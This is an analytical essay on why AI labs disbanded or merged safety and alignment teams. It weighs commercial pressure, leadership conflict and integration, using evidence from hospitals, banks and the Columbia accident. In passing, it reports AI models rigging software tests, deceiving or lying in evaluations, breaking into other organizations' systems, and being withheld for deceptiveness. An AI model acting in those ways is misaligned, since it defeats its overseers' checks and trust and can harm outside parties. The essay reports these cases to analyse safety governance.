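| Conflict among leaders drove people out | Departures cluster after the conflict, and teams that lose their leaders close | OpenAI's Model Behavior team |
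| Researchers changed their minds about alignment | Researchers choose to work on current models after seeing results that support the change | Superalignment |
| Only names and managers changed | The same people carry on with the same work | Superalignment |
| Safety works better inside model development | Safety staff keep their numbers and resources and gain influence | Google's 2026 transfer of its responsibility team out of DeepMind |

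Commercial pressure, leadership conflict and integration can all weaken the same team. We also need to separate managers' motives from the effects of their decisions. A manager might merge two teams just to save time on meetings, but still weaken alignment research if the researchers' new boss keeps asking them to fix problems with the next launch.

### Commercial pressure

Salib (2024), a law professor, made the fullest case for this explanation in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously*, a few days after Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned. OpenAI had the best models, talented colleagues and immense resources, so he considered it arguably the best place in the world to work on a problem that both men took deadly seriously. Salib reasoned that they would leave only if the company had clearly stopped supporting the work.

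He thought it more likely that OpenAI had put profit ahead of public safety than that Superalignment had become obsolete and its leaders were trying to stay relevant. He rejected the second explanation because both leaders could have moved to equally prestigious work on making models more capable.

Leike joined Anthropic the same month he left OpenAI and continued with many of the same subjects, which weakens the assumption that leaving meant giving up the best chance to work on alignment. His move suggests that he expected better conditions at Anthropic, which is consistent with either a shortage of computing power at OpenAI or a personal falling-out. The refused requests for computing power are stronger evidence of a shortage because they concern resources directly.

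Commercial pressure can also leave safety staff with less time, even if their funding isn't cut. David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI in autumn 2026, wrote that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" and failed to take enough care, according to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down.

Commercial pressure probably affects some kinds of safety work more than others. Anthropic told investors that its brand and finances could suffer if it failed to manage safety risks, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. OpenAI now gets most of its revenue from businesses, and its president, Greg Brockman, said that winning them requires building confidence in its technology (Ryan, *OpenAI Could Go Public In 2027 As Greg Brockman Signals IPO Readiness*). Investors therefore have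 good reason to fund a filter that prevents a scandal next month, but less reason to fund research on supervising superhuman systems, which may take years to become useful and which competitors can copy once it is published.

Of the five explanations, commercial pressure leads most directly to the common story that safeguards grow at the expense of alignment. But some alignment work helps sales, since few customers want a model that cheats at its tasks. How a company earns money also matters. According to Frontier Voices, Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, has argued that advertising encourages sycophancy because it rewards companies for keeping users engaged.

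### The stock market listings

If the commercial pressure comes from investors, it should increase around a stock market listing. Anthropic (2026) announced on June 1 that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration for a share sale, and its shares began trading on November 19. Dina (2026) reports that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff in August that the company would go public in 2027 or sooner. The Financial Times described the disputed breakup of OpenAI's Preparedness team as streamlining for that listing.

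SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* predicted that analysts might consider Anthropic slow and "too safe" if OpenAI released a more powerful chatbot first. Analysts would have little power to force a change. Anthropic's seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes, and a trust elects four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). On the day of the listing, chief executive Dario Amodei promised not to bend to "either business or political pressure" (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*).

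Anthropic's spending commitments may put more pressure on it than its shareholders do. The company has committed to about $895 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, or about $68 billion a year at that rate, which is less than the payments due in the coming year. Anthropic isn't about to run out of money, because it had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and raised more in the listing. But it needs revenue to keep growing, regardless of who controls the board.

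The early evidence on how Anthropic responds is mixed. Anthropic acknowledged in its prospectus that new models might arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the same document that the company would not slow AI development on its own and was playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

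A month later, Anthropic postponed the training of its next model by about six weeks. It had also stopped developing most new product features that spring while preparing to file. Both decisions are hard to explain if Anthropic put investors' wishes first, though better security also makes a company more attractive to investors. Neither decision shows how Anthropic would act after a year of disappointing results.

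Google DeepMind fits this explanation least well. Its parent company has had public shareholders since 2004, yet DeepMind's AGI safety team nearly doubled in 2023 and early 2024, and in 2026 it was still running debate experiments with no immediate commercial use. Google can fund such research with profits from its other businesses. The pressure on a lab may therefore depend more on its need for money than on whether it has public shareholders.

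### Conflict among leaders

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, attributed much of what followed to the board crisis of November 2023. After Sam Altman returned as chief executive, three directors who had focused on AGI safety lost their seats. "That sort of sealed the deal," Kokotajlo told Goldman. He thought Altman and Brockman had been "consolidating power" since then and that staff focused on AGI safety were "increasingly marginalized". He acknowledged that he could not see what was happening behind the scenes.

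The conflict could have hurt the team even if nobody wanted to punish it. A team with no product to sell depends on senior people to argue for its budget. Sutskever was Superalignment's main advocate, and he reportedly stopped directing its work soon after the crisis. Most of Kahn's sources said the team's shortage of computing power then got worse.

Losing its leaders does not fully explain why Superalignment closed. OpenAI named John Schulman scientific lead for alignment the same week and could have put him in charge of the team.

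The crisis probably accelerated a decline that had already begun. Kokotajlo said that before the crisis he was already concerned about OpenAI's culture and had started to consider leaving. One of Kahn's sources said the team had been short of computing power from the start.

The leadership conflict explanation is weakest for Model Behavior, the team that shaped ChatGPT's personality. OpenAI merged it into a larger group in August 2025, almost two years after the November 2023 board crisis. The team's founder, Joanne Jang, stayed at the company to start another research team, and no account of the merger mentions a quarrel.

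### A change of mind about alignment

Alignment researchers may have stopped needing a separate team because of something they had learned. In the 2023 AXRP podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, Leike discussed a plan to align superintelligent systems, which did not yet exist. OpenAI and Google DeepMind's AGI team have since argued for learning from current models instead.

Some lab researchers have also become more hopeful. In January 2026, Leike wrote in *Alignment is not solved* that the problem "increasingly looks solvable". He explained that nobody could be sure in advance that models would stay aligned as developers used much more reinforcement learning, which might have taught them to secretly pursue their own goals. Early models trained this way did behave badly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet often rigged software tests, and OpenAI's o1 and o3 deceived people in evaluations or lied.

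*The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), a March post on Windows on Theory, a blog run by the computer scientist Boaz Barak, reports that more capable models have also been more aligned on several measures, including how well they follow their developer's written specification. But the post adds that alignment isn't improving fast enough to match the higher stakes of greater capabilities.

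Other statements from inside the labs stress how much is left to do. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay adapted from a document for Anthropic employees, calls most current models "pretty well aligned" but argues that the problem is still hard and unsolved. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said in October 2025 that value alignment was "definitively not solved", according to Frontier Voices. In September 2026 OpenAI published an essay calling for "extreme caution" and saying the company would hold back further scaling as needed.

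These people disagree less than their titles suggest. The optimists are encouraged by the behavior of current models, but none claims to have solved alignment for much more capable ones. Even their view of current models needs some revision, because both optimistic posts appeared before the labs disclosed that summer that their agents had broken into other organizations' systems. Observed behavior is also a flawed measure of progress, because a developer who trains away every fault that testers find may end up with either an aligned model or one whose remaining faults are harder to find.

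A problem becoming easier is not necessarily a reason to close the team working on it. "Just because a problem is solvable, this doesn’t mean it’s solved," Leike says in Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*. In the same article, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks the risk is "very elastic to how much people try". He has estimated that the existential risk from misalignment could fall to 7% with international coordination and significant investment in safety. If he is right, progress makes each additional researcher more valuable until the problem is nearly solved.

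Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers seem to have moved away from sparse autoencoders because poor results changed their minds. A similar change of mind is a poor explanation for the end of OpenAI's Superalignment team, since both of its leaders still wanted to do the work. OpenAI also disbanded the team in May 2024, months before it released o1, so nobody there could have been reassured by how well later models turned out.

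### Only names and managers changed

Labs often say that a reorganization left the work alone. OpenAI said so about Preparedness in 2026, and Google about its responsibility team.

In some cases, the work probably continued after the reorganization. Anthropic seems mostly to have renamed existing groups when it created Safeguards and the Safeguards Research Team. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) found no sign that anyone in Preparedness had lost a job. According to Kokotajlo, even some former members of Superalignment continued similar projects elsewhere in OpenAI.

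Superalignment is still the worst case for this explanation, because so many of its researchers left.

Limits on publishing can also make alignment work less valuable, even if the number of researchers and their subject stay the same. Kokotajlo described a "chilling effect" on OpenAI employees who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI, and said that the communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what could be published. Suppose a researcher finds that a common training method teaches models to hide their mistakes. If the company does not let her publish, its own models may improve, but other labs will keep using the method.

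### The case for integration

Labs cite integration more often than any other reason. Mark Chen cited it when OpenAI merged safety and research in 2026, and Sundar Pichai cited it when Google moved its responsibility teams into DeepMind in 2024.

The argument is sensible, but a company that wanted to cut alignment research could use the same words. OpenAI also said it was "integrating" Superalignment when it closed the team. If safety work is better done close to model development, Google's 2026 decision to move its responsibility team out of DeepMind is hard to explain.

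### Evidence from hospitals, banks and spaceflight

Other industries have had to choose between separate and embedded safety staff for much longer, and some of the results support each side.

The clearest evidence for embedding comes from a hospital study, *Pharmacist Participation on Physician Rounds and Adverse Drug Events in the Intensive Care Unit* (Leape et al., 1999), in which a senior pharmacist joined doctors on their rounds. Pharmacists normally check a prescription after a doctor has written it, but on rounds the pharmacist could advise while the doctor was still deciding what to prescribe.

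In the unit with a pharmacist, preventable injuries from prescribing errors fell by 66%, from 10.4 to 3.5 per 1,000 days of patient care. The rate hardly changed in a comparison unit without one. Doctors accepted 99% of the pharmacist's recommendations on prescribing. The study covered only two units, and the researchers did not randomly choose which one got the pharmacist, but the difference was large.

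Chen makes much the same argument, since he wants safety staff involved before developers make their decisions. But a doctor usually loses little by taking a pharmacist's advice to change a dose, while an AI developer that takes its safety staff's advice could lose a billion dollars in sales or fall behind a rival.

Banks are a better comparison when safety is expensive, because a risk manager who blocks a trade costs the bank money right away. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2013) scored large US banks on the strength and independence of their risk management. The measures included whether a bank had a chief risk officer among its top executives, how that officer's pay compared with the chief executive's, and how active the board's risk committee was.

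Banks that scored higher before the 2008 financial crisis had fewer bad loans and a lower risk of extreme losses during it. They also earned better returns. The researchers adjusted for other differences between banks, but cautious banks may both appoint powerful risk officers and make safer loans, so independence may not explain all of these results.

The loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003 shows what can go wrong when safety staff lack both their own funding and enough technical knowledge. A piece of foam struck the shuttle's wing during launch, and managers decided it was not a danger. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that safety staff attended the meetings but were passive. They depended on the shuttle program for funding, and the program's engineers usually had more information and better analysis. The board recommended an independent technical authority and separate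 funding for safety. It investigated only one accident, in hindsight, so its findings are weaker evidence than a comparison of many organizations.

Together, the three cases suggest that a lab should embed some safety staff among its developers and protect the safety staff's budget and right to object. A separate department that sees a model only at the end could be as ineffective as Columbia's safety staff. An embedded team whose manager wants to ship the model may advise well on small problems but stay quiet about a large one.

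The comparison is limited because hospital staff know which doses are dangerous, whereas alignment researchers are still working out what to look for. Part of their job is research, and none of these studies measured whether embedded staff still had time for it.

### How to tell integration from a cut

If a lab really is integrating its safety work, the number of alignment researchers and their computing power should not fall, and the researchers should be able to delay a release and continue to publish. The table applies these tests to three reorganizations.

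| | OpenAI moves Superalignment's staff into other research teams, 2024 | Google DeepMind puts AGI safety and Gemini safety in one organization, 2024 | OpenAI puts its safety teams under its head of alignment, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Seven of the 12 authors of the team's main paper had left by August, some before the change | AGI team grew by 37% in the first part of 2024 | No total published; three alignment-related staff dismissed in October |
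| Computing power | Executives had refused requests; later amounts unpublished | No project was short of it in early 2025, according to Rohin Shah | Unpublished |
| Authority to delay a release | None known | A separate forum approves releases | OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra |
| Published research | Kokotajlo reported a "chilling effect" | Continued, with an overview in July 2026 | Continued in late 2026 |

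OpenAI's 2024 integration of Superalignment into other teams looks much more like a cut. Managers may have believed that the work would go better there, but the company lost many of the people who knew how to do it. Integration doesn't have to weaken alignment research, since Google DeepMind's alignment team grew while its researchers worked alongside the staff responsible for Gemini's safety. It's harder to judge Google DeepMind after 2024, because the team has published no later growth figures.

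The 2026 merger at OpenAI is too recent to judge firmly, and most of the relevant numbers are missing. The best sign is that OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September. Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation* reports that Saachi Jain, the head of Safety Systems, said the model had done poorly on alignment tests and was more deceptive. Jain could therefore publicly give an alignment failure as the reason for stopping a major launch, two months after her team began reporting to a research executive.

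Even so, this decision was fairly easy. Customers would not have wanted a model that often ignored instructions, and OpenAI released another model, GPT-6.1 Sol, the next day. We would learn more about the safety teams' authority if customers loved a model and it passed every test of usefulness, but the alignment researchers could no longer follow its written reasoning. If Mia Glaese or Jain could hold that model back for three months while a competitor released its own, the merger would have given safety staff the influence that Chen promised.
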